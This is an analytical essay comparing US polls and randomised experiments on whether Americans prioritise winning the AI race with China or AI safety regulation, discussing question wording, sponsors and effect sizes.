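In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. According to its report *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The 43% could be mistaken for a collapse in support when compared with Gallup's 79%.

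Most of the gap comes from which answers each organisation counted. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) splits the 43% into 22% "extremely" and 21% "very" important. Adding those who said "somewhat" gives 77%, between RAND's 72% and Gallup's 79%. If RAND had counted only scores of 9 and 10, it would have reported about 45%, close to Pew's 43%.

| Survey | Date | What people rated | Strongest answer | Wider group |
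|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership | 37% (10 out of 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| RAND | Spring 2025 | Concern about a Chinese lead | 38% (10 out of 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | April–May 2025 | Importance of having more advanced AI than other countries | – | 79% (important) |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Concern about foreign nations winning | 16% (extremely) | 60% (at least somewhat) |
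| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Importance of US leadership | 22% (extremely) | 77% (at least somewhat) |

Numbered scales seem to attract more extreme answers than scales made of words. In RAND's question on American leadership, 37% chose 10 but only 7% chose 9, and 13% chose the midpoint. Many people who chose 10 might have settled for "very important" on a scale made of words. Consistent with this, Verasight found 16% "extremely concerned" a few months after RAND found 38% at the top of its scale of concern about China. But Verasight asked about foreign nations in general and didn't name China, which may explain some of the difference.

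The year between the surveys may also matter, because Americans have become more negative about AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports on polls by the British research firm Public First. In 2025, 40% of its American respondents expected AI to make society better and 36% expected it to make society worse. In 2026, 31% said better and 40% said worse. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports a similar change. People who think AI does harm have less reason to want their country to be best at it, although they may still not want China to be. Pew's topline gives no earlier result for its leadership question, so it can't show whether support fell. But the wider groups in 2025 and 2026 were so similar that there is little sign of a large drop.

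The high figures also call for caution because RAND, Gallup and Pew asked about leadership without asking people to rate other goals for AI alongside it. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel how important each of several goals should be in the government's approach to AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives approximate results. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

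People rated each goal separately, so they could have called all of them very important. The share who gave competition with China high importance is close to Pew's 43%, which suggests that including other goals did not lower it much. Pew's figure alone could not show whether 43% was high or low for a goal of AI policy, but next to the other goals it is low. The timing may have widened the gap a little, because the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown that same month and the danger of losing control of AI was in the news. That would not explain why protecting workers scored almost as high. The wording may also have lowered the rating for competition, because "competing" describes a struggle, and some people who would like their country to lead may not want one.

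### Who Americans think is ahead

Politicians who make the race argument usually speak of keeping a lead, but few Americans think the United States has one, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey. In that survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Pew finished its interviews more than two weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so these answers were not a reaction to that model. On the day Pew published the results, Trump said, "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way," the South China Morning Post reported.

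Public First got nearly the opposite answer the same month. Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that 51% of Public First's American respondents put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead. Pew's "not sure" and "about equal" answers can't account for the difference, because among people who named a country, 25% chose the United States in Pew's survey and 68% did in Public First's. Wording may explain part of the gap. Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, while Dahlkamp describes the Public First result as being about which country is the "dominant AI superpower", a phrase that could remind people of American companies and military strength. A gap this wide also suggests that many people have no firm opinion and answer based on what the question brings to mind.

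Gallup's 2025 results, like Pew's, show low confidence. Vigers and Lall report that 22% thought the United States was falling behind other countries, 34% thought it was keeping pace, 12% thought it was moving ahead, and 32% were unsure. These answers are about direction, so someone could believe that America leads but is losing ground. Only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). In 1965, nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space.

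These beliefs complicate any survey question about "America's lead", including the one Change Research asked in 2025. A respondent who thinks China is already ahead may read it as a question about catching up, or may decide there is no lead to protect. Thinking the US is behind might make speed seem more urgent to her, but it might also weaken the race argument by making her wonder why China's lead hasn't yet done the harm she keeps hearing about.

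Pew Research Center's figures for men and women give no sign that feeling behind makes people keener to race. Women were more likely than men to say that China was ahead (41% vs. 31%) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36% vs. 50%). This only compares men with women, though, and women who think China is ahead may still care more about leadership than other women do. RAND had also found that men rated American leadership more highly.

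The differences by age are larger. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 51% of those aged 50 to 64, 37% of those aged 30 to 49, and 26% of adults under 30. In the youngest group, 36% called it not too or not at all important, but 63% called it at least somewhat important.

Younger adults' weaker support for the race may have little to do with AI. In a survey about American power in general, Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, found millennials and Generation Z more ambivalent about its value than older people. But young people have also turned against AI particularly fast. In the Public First polls that Dahlkamp describes, Americans aged 18 to 24 expected AI to improve society by a margin of 4 points in 2025, but a year later they expected it to make society worse by a margin of 13 points. If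 today's young adults keep their views, support for the race will shrink as they replace older voters, but it may not if people grow keener on national power as they age. A single survey can't show whether young adults' views will change with age.

### Are the public and the policy in step?

RAND concludes that public opinion is in sync with the administration's AI Action Plan, "at least for now". It writes that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. RAND surveyed people before the plan was published in July 2025, so respondents were not simply repeating its language.

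RAND is right about the broad aim. Its own survey, Gallup's and Pew's all found that more than 70% of Americans attach at least some importance to leading in AI. The claim that leading is a top priority is much weaker. RAND asked people to rate American leadership and their concern about a Chinese lead, but a high rating for one goal can't show where it ranks among others. A voter who gives AI leadership a 10 might also give cheaper health care a 10. When the Associated Press and NORC asked about several goals, all of them for AI policy, competing with China came below keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

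"Dominance" is also more than RAND's respondents endorsed. The administration wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, while RAND asked about being the world leader, which could mean being slightly ahead. Americans also don't seem to want to develop AI alone. Vigers and Lall found that 42% preferred to develop it with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% independently.

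RAND also did not ask about the plan's measures against federal and state AI rules, and none of the leadership questions mentions those measures or their possible downsides. A respondent who gives American leadership a 10 could want more research funding, tighter limits on selling chips to China, lighter rules, or the federal AI standards that Senator Cantwell proposed as a way to win. Support for American leadership implies support for deregulation only if people also accept premises 2 to 4, about the downsides of rules.

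Many of the 37% who gave a 10 might accept weaker safety rules to stay ahead, since they had called American leadership critical to the national interest, but RAND's survey can't show how many. Similarly, very few Americans in Carnegie Endowment's survey on American power called their country's global power unimportant, yet Carnegie doubted that the public would bear significant costs to remain more powerful than China.

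## The case that the public puts safety first

Most Americans choose safety rules when a survey question presents a trade-off, but the share depends on what might be lost. At least 80% choose rules when the only downside is slower development, but the share falls to about half in several surveys that mention losing ground to China.

### Opinion before anyone names a cost

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much. When the center interviewed nearly all of the same people in February and March, 65% said too little, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own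 areas rose by 12 points over the same period, so some opinions related to AI did change.

Three polls also found that nearly two-thirds of the public thinks AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, with 19% calling the pace about right and 2% calling it too slow. YouGov also found 63% in July, using an opt-in panel. Labow reports that 64% told the Associated Press and NORC in late September that AI was developing too fast in the United States. The AI executives' call for a slowdown that month can't explain this result, because the earlier polls found the same level of concern. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower figure in September, half of voters.

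The Associated Press and NORC also found more people who thought AI was moving too slowly, 8% compared with 2% for Pew and YouGov. This may be because the polls offered different answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said "about right", which brings the total for the three answers to 99%. In Pew's poll, 16% said they weren't sure. Some people in the AP-NORC poll probably picked one of the three answers because they had no easy way to say they were unsure.

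Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the United States to slow down. A worried voter could think, as Dario Amodei did in 2023, that an American pause would only help adversaries. The polls on the pace of AI show that people dislike the speed of the race, but they don't show whether people would want the United States to leave it.

### Slower development

Delay is the mildest drawback that pollsters attach to safety rules. In the 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, people were asked whether the government should maintain its safety and security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. Maintaining the rules won by 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure.

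Gallup's wording is fair in that both options have a downside. However, it asked about *maintaining* rules, and a person can want to maintain rules without wanting new ones. In Annenberg's survey, 90% either wanted more regulation or thought the amount was about right, and all of them could comfortably have chosen Gallup's option to maintain rules. Gallup's 9% for speed is more informative than its 80% for rules. It is close to the 8% in Annenberg's survey who thought there was too much regulation, which suggests that fewer than one in ten Americans want less.

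*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that by 86% to 9%, adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was this high even though a requirement sounds like a bigger step than keeping the current rules. The format may have raised support, because Quinnipiac asked people to support or oppose a single proposal and didn't mention anything they might gain from faster development. Some people will agree with almost any proposal that sounds responsible.

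Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the two other options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month that also found Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

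Other polls seem to show far more support for stopping, but that support depends on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause in 2025. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful systems when the only alternative was no regulation, which 17% chose. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, 21% chose the same ban and 66% chose the guardrails. Once people have a middle option, between a fifth and a third want a halt. Most of the others who accept a pause when offered nothing milder would apparently settle for rules.

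Distrust helps to explain why a slower pace bothers so few people. Gallup found that 30% of those who preferred rules to speed trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust both the technology and its builders will not see a delay as much of a loss, though they might if it strengthened someone they distrust even more.

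### Less innovation

Other pollsters asked people to choose between safety and innovation, which sounds more like a benefit than speed does. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% said promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 76% put safety first, 12% put innovation first and 11% weren't sure.

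Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a smaller majority from March 2025, with 62% of voters wanting strict rules to make AI safe and fair, "even if it slows innovation". Another 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that made AI riskier. The word "strict" may have put off people who would accept moderate rules. The other option was also more attractive than in the Fox News poll, because it promised competitiveness as well as innovation. Public concern about AI has also grown since then, so the later polls might have found larger majorities even with the same wording.

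In its 2026 article on AI and China, Change Research says the March 2025 survey found a majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. If this refers to the same question that Change Research quoted in 2025, it slightly overstates what voters accepted. The quoted wording gave slower innovation as the downside of strict rules and mentioned competitiveness only as an advantage of the other option. A voter could accept slower innovation while assuming that American companies would remain ahead.

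### A Chinese lead

People who make the race argument warn that China could take the lead, which they consider worse than slower innovation. Surveys that mention this possibility have much more varied results.

Fox News found no sign that China changed people's answers. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that about eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the United States. About two in ten preferred to advance rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China". Pollsters drew the voters at random from a national voter file, which makes this one of the better samples among surveys that name China. But the question presented staying ahead only as a benefit of speed. It didn't tell people that a careful approach might put China in front, so those who assumed that America could be careful and still lead saw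 no trade-off in choosing caution.

In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they preferred stricter AI rules, even if these might give China the lead in AI, or looser ones. A majority chose stricter rules. Change Research's article gives no percentage, so the majority could be anything from 51% to the 80% that Fox News found. A bare majority would mean that mentioning China had greatly reduced support for regulation.

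In May 2026 POLITICO asked people whether they would put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if that meant China developed faster, or put beating China first, even if that meant fewer safeguards. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) gives the results for people who voted for Trump in 2024. Those who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

This even split is the best result for the race argument in any of these trade-off questions. It came from Trump's most committed supporters, who had heard their own president say that America must win, so the country as a whole would probably lean further towards safety. Trump's voters as a whole also leaned towards safety, because a majority of his other voters chose it. But when Republicans hold the White House, the race argument can affect policy without winning over the whole country, since an even split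 among the president's core supporters gives him little reason to change course.

Only 13% of these Trump voters said the government should stay out of AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles, with companies working out the details. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea that no regulation" is best, though he also thought Americans did not want to shut AI down. His reading of the poll deserves some weight because he had helped write a plan for removing regulation.

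The AI Policy Institute's polling also shows a weaker preference for safety when the question mentions China. In its June 2024 survey of 1,040 people, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being first. According to TIME, the same poll asked whether the United States should use its advantage to prevent *any* country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements", or build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Half chose prevention, 23% chose speed, and roughly a quarter chose neither.

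The drop from 75% to 50% can't be attributed to China alone. Stopping every country from building powerful AI is a far more ambitious policy than being careful at home, and some cautious respondents may have thought it impossible. The poll is also more than two years old. When the institute ran it, American models had a larger lead over Chinese ones, and few voters had heard of DeepSeek.

In its June 2026 poll, the institute asked voters about a proposal for the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards. It told them that opponents feared such agreements would slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Voters supported the proposal by 55% to 26%. They supported formal safety reviews of advanced models by 65% to 19%, after reading an opposing case that mentioned red tape and slower innovation but not China.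 China is only one possible reason for the gap, because the opponents of shared standards also warned about giving foreign governments influence over American companies, which is unpopular whatever people think of AI.

Some voters may find the warning about China unconvincing because they don't expect AI to help America against China. In its February–March survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have on American competition with China over the next ten years. Only 5% expected a positive impact, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% weren't sure. The question is ambiguous, because a "negative" impact could mean that China pulls ahead or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Respondents who meant the first might want the country to move faster. Either way, few respondents seem to share the hope in Washington that AI will secure America's position.

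| Survey | Date | What caution might cost | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | April–May 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% (opposed standards) |
| Change Research | March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Balara (Fox News) | May 2026 | Innovation | 80% | 19% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Innovation | 76% | 12% |
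| Balara (Fox News) | December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| TIME (AI Policy Institute) | June 2024 | Outpacing China | 50% | 23% |
| Change Research | April 2026 | The lead in AI, to China | Majority | – |
| POLITICO, MAGA Trump voters | May 2026 | China developing faster | 42% | 42% |
| POLITICO, other Trump voters | May 2026 | China developing faster | 54% | – |

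### Cheap answers

People who tell a pollster that they would accept slower development don't have to live with it. None of these questions specifies how large the sacrifice would be, so respondents could be picturing a delay of a week or ten years. Vigers and Lall also note that Gallup did not explore which rules people wanted to keep. People who agree on "safety" may have quite different rules in mind, from protecting children's data to preventing AI from escaping human control.

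The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll gives a rough idea of how much support for safety measures would disappear if people heard the arguments against them. The institute gave voters some statements without an opposing argument, such as that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Between 82% and 86% agreed with these statements, and only 6% to 8% disagreed. For other proposals, it gave a case for and a case against. Government testing of AI models got 59% support and 23% opposition when voters were told that critics say it could slow American AI development. Required cybersecurity protections got 70% support and 14% opposition. The proposals also differ from the statements in content, and an off switch is hard to oppose. Still, it seems reasonable to take ten or twenty points off any result where people heard no opposing argument.

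Many people who choose safety may also think they aren't giving anything up. A voter who rejects premise 2 (regulation slows development) can support safety tests "even if" China takes the lead because she doesn't expect the tests to let China take it. The pollster counts her with people who reject premise 4 and would accept a Chinese lead. Her support is less secure than theirs, because convincing evidence that regulation causes long delays could change her mind. To tell the two groups apart, a pollster would have to ask people, before they choose, whether they think the rules would make America lose its lead.

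### Safety from whom?

The AI Policy Institute worded the careful option to include a national security benefit in 2024, and did something similar in June 2026. It told voters that some leaders wanted to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials feared that releasing advanced models without review would create serious national security risks. The safety option mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Voters preferred focusing on safety review to focusing on helping companies by 69% to 19%.

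People who worry about China can also have good reasons to pick the safety option, so picking it may not mean putting safety ahead of competition. By 71% to 17%, voters in the same poll prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage over giving developers the freedom to innovate. Since 69% chose safety review, at least 40% of the sample must have chosen both safety review and strategic advantage (69 plus 71, minus 100). For these voters, testing a model before release may be part of competing with China.

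The polls are hard to read as a vote against competing with China, but they may be even harder to reconcile with the race argument's assumption that a voter worried about China will want fewer rules. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked which of two approaches people preferred for keeping America's lead over China. Although the question took the goal of leading for granted, only 25% chose subsidies and limited regulation to speed up America, while 45% chose export controls and security requirements to restrict China. The first option might have done better without the subsidies, which many opponents of regulation dislike.

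### Caution without government

People can also favour safety without favouring regulation. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, where about 80% wanted a careful approach, Balara found no agreement on who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Some of the voters who favour caution would therefore leave oversight to the industry.

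Gallup's respondents were similarly divided. Nearly all (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but 54% said the government should make rules for companies and 53% said companies should agree on a shared set. Asked about safety tests before release, 72% wanted independent experts to run them, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to test its own systems. People could evidently give more than one answer.

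When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. The institute justified government-led standards by mentioning risks to the public and to national security, which may have raised support for them, but this wording alone probably wouldn't produce a gap of about 40 points. Most people seem willing to have the government enforce safety rules, but they care more about safety than about government enforcement.

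### Who paid for the polls

Several sponsors of these polls, including the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, want more caution or regulation. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI threatens their work. The campaign found that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology, and it called the issue "vote-moving". But as Jones describes the result, it compares how popular each idea was, so it doesn't show which people would choose if they could have only one.

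The September 2026 poll behind *Trump and AI* is harder to judge, because the document names neither a sponsor nor a polling firm. Its sample description closely resembles that of the AI Policy Institute's June poll, including the 1,007 likely voters from web panels and the weighting by attention checks. The same people may have been involved in both polls, or the two may only have used a common method. The September question is at least short and neutral, asking people what they prioritise most when it comes to AI.

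Bias from sponsors with an interest in regulation cannot explain the main result. Gallup's partner was a think tank concerned with American technological strength, and their finding that 80% would accept slower development does little to help that cause. The Fox News polls, which a Democratic and a Republican firm direct jointly, found majorities of about 80%, larger than the 69% that the AI Policy Institute found for safety review. Even after asking people to consider a Chinese lead, the conservative group America's New Majority Project found that 50% favored limits on AI and 33% favored the fastest possible development.

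### What the objections leave standing

The most reliable finding is that few people want fewer rules for the sake of speed. When pollsters present slower development or less innovation as the downside of rules, between 9% and 20% of the public take this position, regardless of who pays for the poll or how respondents are found. Vague wording can't explain this, because it should make faster innovation as easy to support as safety. Politicians who say that voters want AI companies freed from safety rules are wrong about most voters.

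A majority would probably also accept some delay, although nobody has measured how much. A short safety test before release would fit what people say they want, but the polls provide no basis for assuming they would accept a delay of several years.

The claim that Americans would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for safer AI has weaker support. The Fox News question didn't ask respondents to accept a Chinese lead, the size of Change Research's majority is unknown, and POLITICO found an even split among Trump's core supporters. Because the polls differ in their samples, dates and policies, they also can't show how much of the lower support is due to China. Yet none of them found that more Americans overall favored speed than safety. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll and the America's New Majority Project poll, half the public, with China in mind, chose restrictions. Even if everyone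 who chose neither option had sided with speed, the result would have been a tie.

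## Randomised experiments on race messages

A framing experiment could show how much a message about China changes support for safety rules, which separate polls can't. The only large experiment to test a message about a US–China AI race appears to be one from 2018. Its call to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views, but the questions were about military investment and cooperation with China, so the result is weak evidence about support for rules on AI companies.

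### An arms-race experiment from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the experiment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford University, as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults (GovAI, 2019). According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They also read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command.

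Zhang and Dafoe then divided people at random into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more, and the others each read a short news article. The first article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The second warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

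Finally, everyone rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The second statement included common safety standards as an example, so it comes close to a question about mutual limits.

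On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The stay-ahead and Hawking articles made little difference. The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment, and its readers agreed more with cooperation than with investment.

The size of that drop is unclear. GovAI gives it as "27%" in both the web version and the full report, without explaining whether this means 27 percentage points, 27% of the level in the group that read no article, or 0.27 points on the answer scale. The appendix, GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, has no table of effects for this experiment. A drop of 0.27 points seems the most likely meaning, because GovAI compared average scores when it analysed similar experiments in the same survey. That would be a modest effect, whereas a drop of 27 percentage points would be extraordinary for one short article.

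The drop may also have been due to chance. GovAI compared the readers of each of three articles with the group that read no article, on two statements, which made six comparisons. Even if no article had an effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the usual 5% level. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war but had no clear effect. Musk may have been more persuasive, or Hawking's words about humanity may have drawn attention away from the danger. Since each article quoted a different person, the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument.

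The results for the stay-ahead article don't show that race messages are ineffective. All four groups saw a race frame, because even the people who read no article were told that an arms race with China was beginning. The experiment therefore shows only whether a call to stay ahead adds anything to the news that a race has started. With about 500 people in each group, GovAI could also easily have missed a three- or four-point rise in support for military AI.

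A very large effect is unlikely, though. The article also did not noticeably reduce support for cooperating with China, although a call to stay ahead should lower support for cooperation more than for most other policies.

### People who wanted both

GovAI also checked whether people saw investing in military AI and cooperating with China as opposites. The correlation between agreement with the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would mean no relationship. Knowing that someone wanted more military AI was therefore almost useless for guessing whether they also wanted to cooperate with China.

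GovAI reports that 29% of the people who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more military investment. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, because most supporters of cooperation could still have opposed more investment.

GovAI argues that people who read the Musk article were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive. The correlation in that group was −0.12, compared with −0.06 among people who read no article, −0.03 in the stay-ahead group and −0.01 in the Hawking group. But even a correlation of −0.12 is weak, and with fewer than 500 usable answers in most groups, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.06 between two correlations.

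The low correlation may understate the conflict between the two policies, because people who agree with almost any statement raise it. GovAI would probably have found more conflict if it had made people choose one policy.

Still, wanting both is coherent. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they were building them. A voter can likewise accept that there is an AI contest with China without concluding that her country should avoid all restraints.

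GovAI's experiment did not measure whether the race argument reduces support for domestic regulation. The stay-ahead article called for investment, not deregulation, so the experiment did not test premise 2, that regulation slows development. Someone could want the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China and still want safety tests for chatbots sold at home. The experiment also took place four years before ChatGPT's release, when most Americans had little experience of AI to help them judge what they read.

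### How far other messages move opinion

Newer experiments with other messages about AI give a rough idea of the effect to expect. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies that would keep the country at the cutting edge of technology. This message resembles the race argument, except that it doesn't mention a rival.

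Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0. The optimistic statement lowered support only among people who were pessimistic about AI beforehand.

These effects are small even though Battiston and colleagues required people to answer questions correctly about what they had read before continuing. Voters who glance at an advertisement will take in less. "Intervention" is also broader than regulation, since it could include tax credits for innovation. When people picked specific policies, even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, although the evidence for that increase is borderline.

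The effects also seem to have faded. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants a couple of months later and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error for the difference between any two was about ±5 points. The follow-up could therefore have missed a small remaining effect, but it would probably have detected the original nine-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if it had fully persisted.

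Longer messages may change beliefs about AI more than they change views on regulation. In May 2024, researchers gave American adults either a short definition of AI or the same definition followed by an invented news article of about 400 words. One version described the benefits of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other described risks in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised people's expectations of AI's impact by 0.40 points, and the risks article lowered them by 0.80. The risks article raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the benefits article had no detectable effect on it.

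The groups in that experiment were not perfectly comparable. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not apply the same test to people who read only the definition. The remaining article readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the comparison group, which could explain some of the differences.

A positive message can reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the adoption of AI-enabled technology. Perhaps this is because someone who wants rules to address AI's energy use has less reason to want them after learning that AI also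 helps the environment.

The race argument differs from all of these messages because people can accept it without believing that AI is safe. It is also a warning, and in two of these experiments warnings changed opinion more than promises did. A message about China could therefore change opinion by more than the optimistic statement's 2.6 points. But it has to overcome people's existing worries about AI, whereas the pessimistic messages could build on them.

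### Priorities in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, randomised policies instead of messages. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

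- whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

In one pair, for example, a government would develop national rules for safety, or technology firms would develop international rules for innovation.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time compared with 44%. This understates their preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. Those pairs always split evenly between the two proposals, whatever people thought about safety. In the other 57%, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time:

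$$\frac{0.56 - 0.43 \times 0.5}{0.57} \approx 0.61$$

That is still well below the 80% of Americans who preferred rules to speed in Gallup's 2025 survey. Lundgren and Tallberg included people who failed an attention check in their main results, and careless answers pull the split towards 50%. Their innovation option was also milder than Gallup's, because every proposal was a form of regulation and people could choose innovation without asking for fewer rules.

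The pooled preferences for government over technology firms, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as large, or roughly 3 points each. They also varied between countries, as Lundgren and Tallberg's results show:

| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety (strong preference) | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety (strong preference) | Government | International |
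| United States | Safety (strong preference) | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety (weaker) | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety (weaker) | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety (modest) | No clear preference | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |

The preference for international rules therefore comes from the countries that are not leading in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading powers are less willing to accept such rules because of their countries' competitive position. This is plausible, but China and the United States differ from the other five countries in many other ways. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but by too little to rule out chance ($p = 0.072$).

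Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied which proposals people compared, but gave everyone the same balanced introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in each area. The 12-point gap therefore measures how much a safety aim adds to a proposal's appeal, given the opinions people already hold. The experiment didn't test how many people would change their minds if they heard that safety rules would help China. To test that, researchers would have to show a race message to a random half of the respondents before they made their choices, and see whether the gap was smaller in that half.

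The results on warfare hint that thinking about military advantage may not make people much keener on innovation. The introduction to that topic mentioned battlefield advantage as a benefit of AI, yet people preferred safety over innovation about as strongly for military AI as for AI in workplaces or policing. But the same introduction described the risks of military AI, which could have pushed people back towards safety.

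### The missing experiment

No randomised study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a message about China with a control and then measured support for domestic AI regulation. Pollsters have run before-and-after tests and asked people to rate messages, but without a control group.

The closest attempts are very small. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people recruited from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military. They had to decide whether to order an immediate strike, and 38% did. This group thought US–China cooperation more likely than the others did. For example, they gave a 19% chance that the two countries would pause AI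 development together within the next 100 years, compared with 13% among the others.

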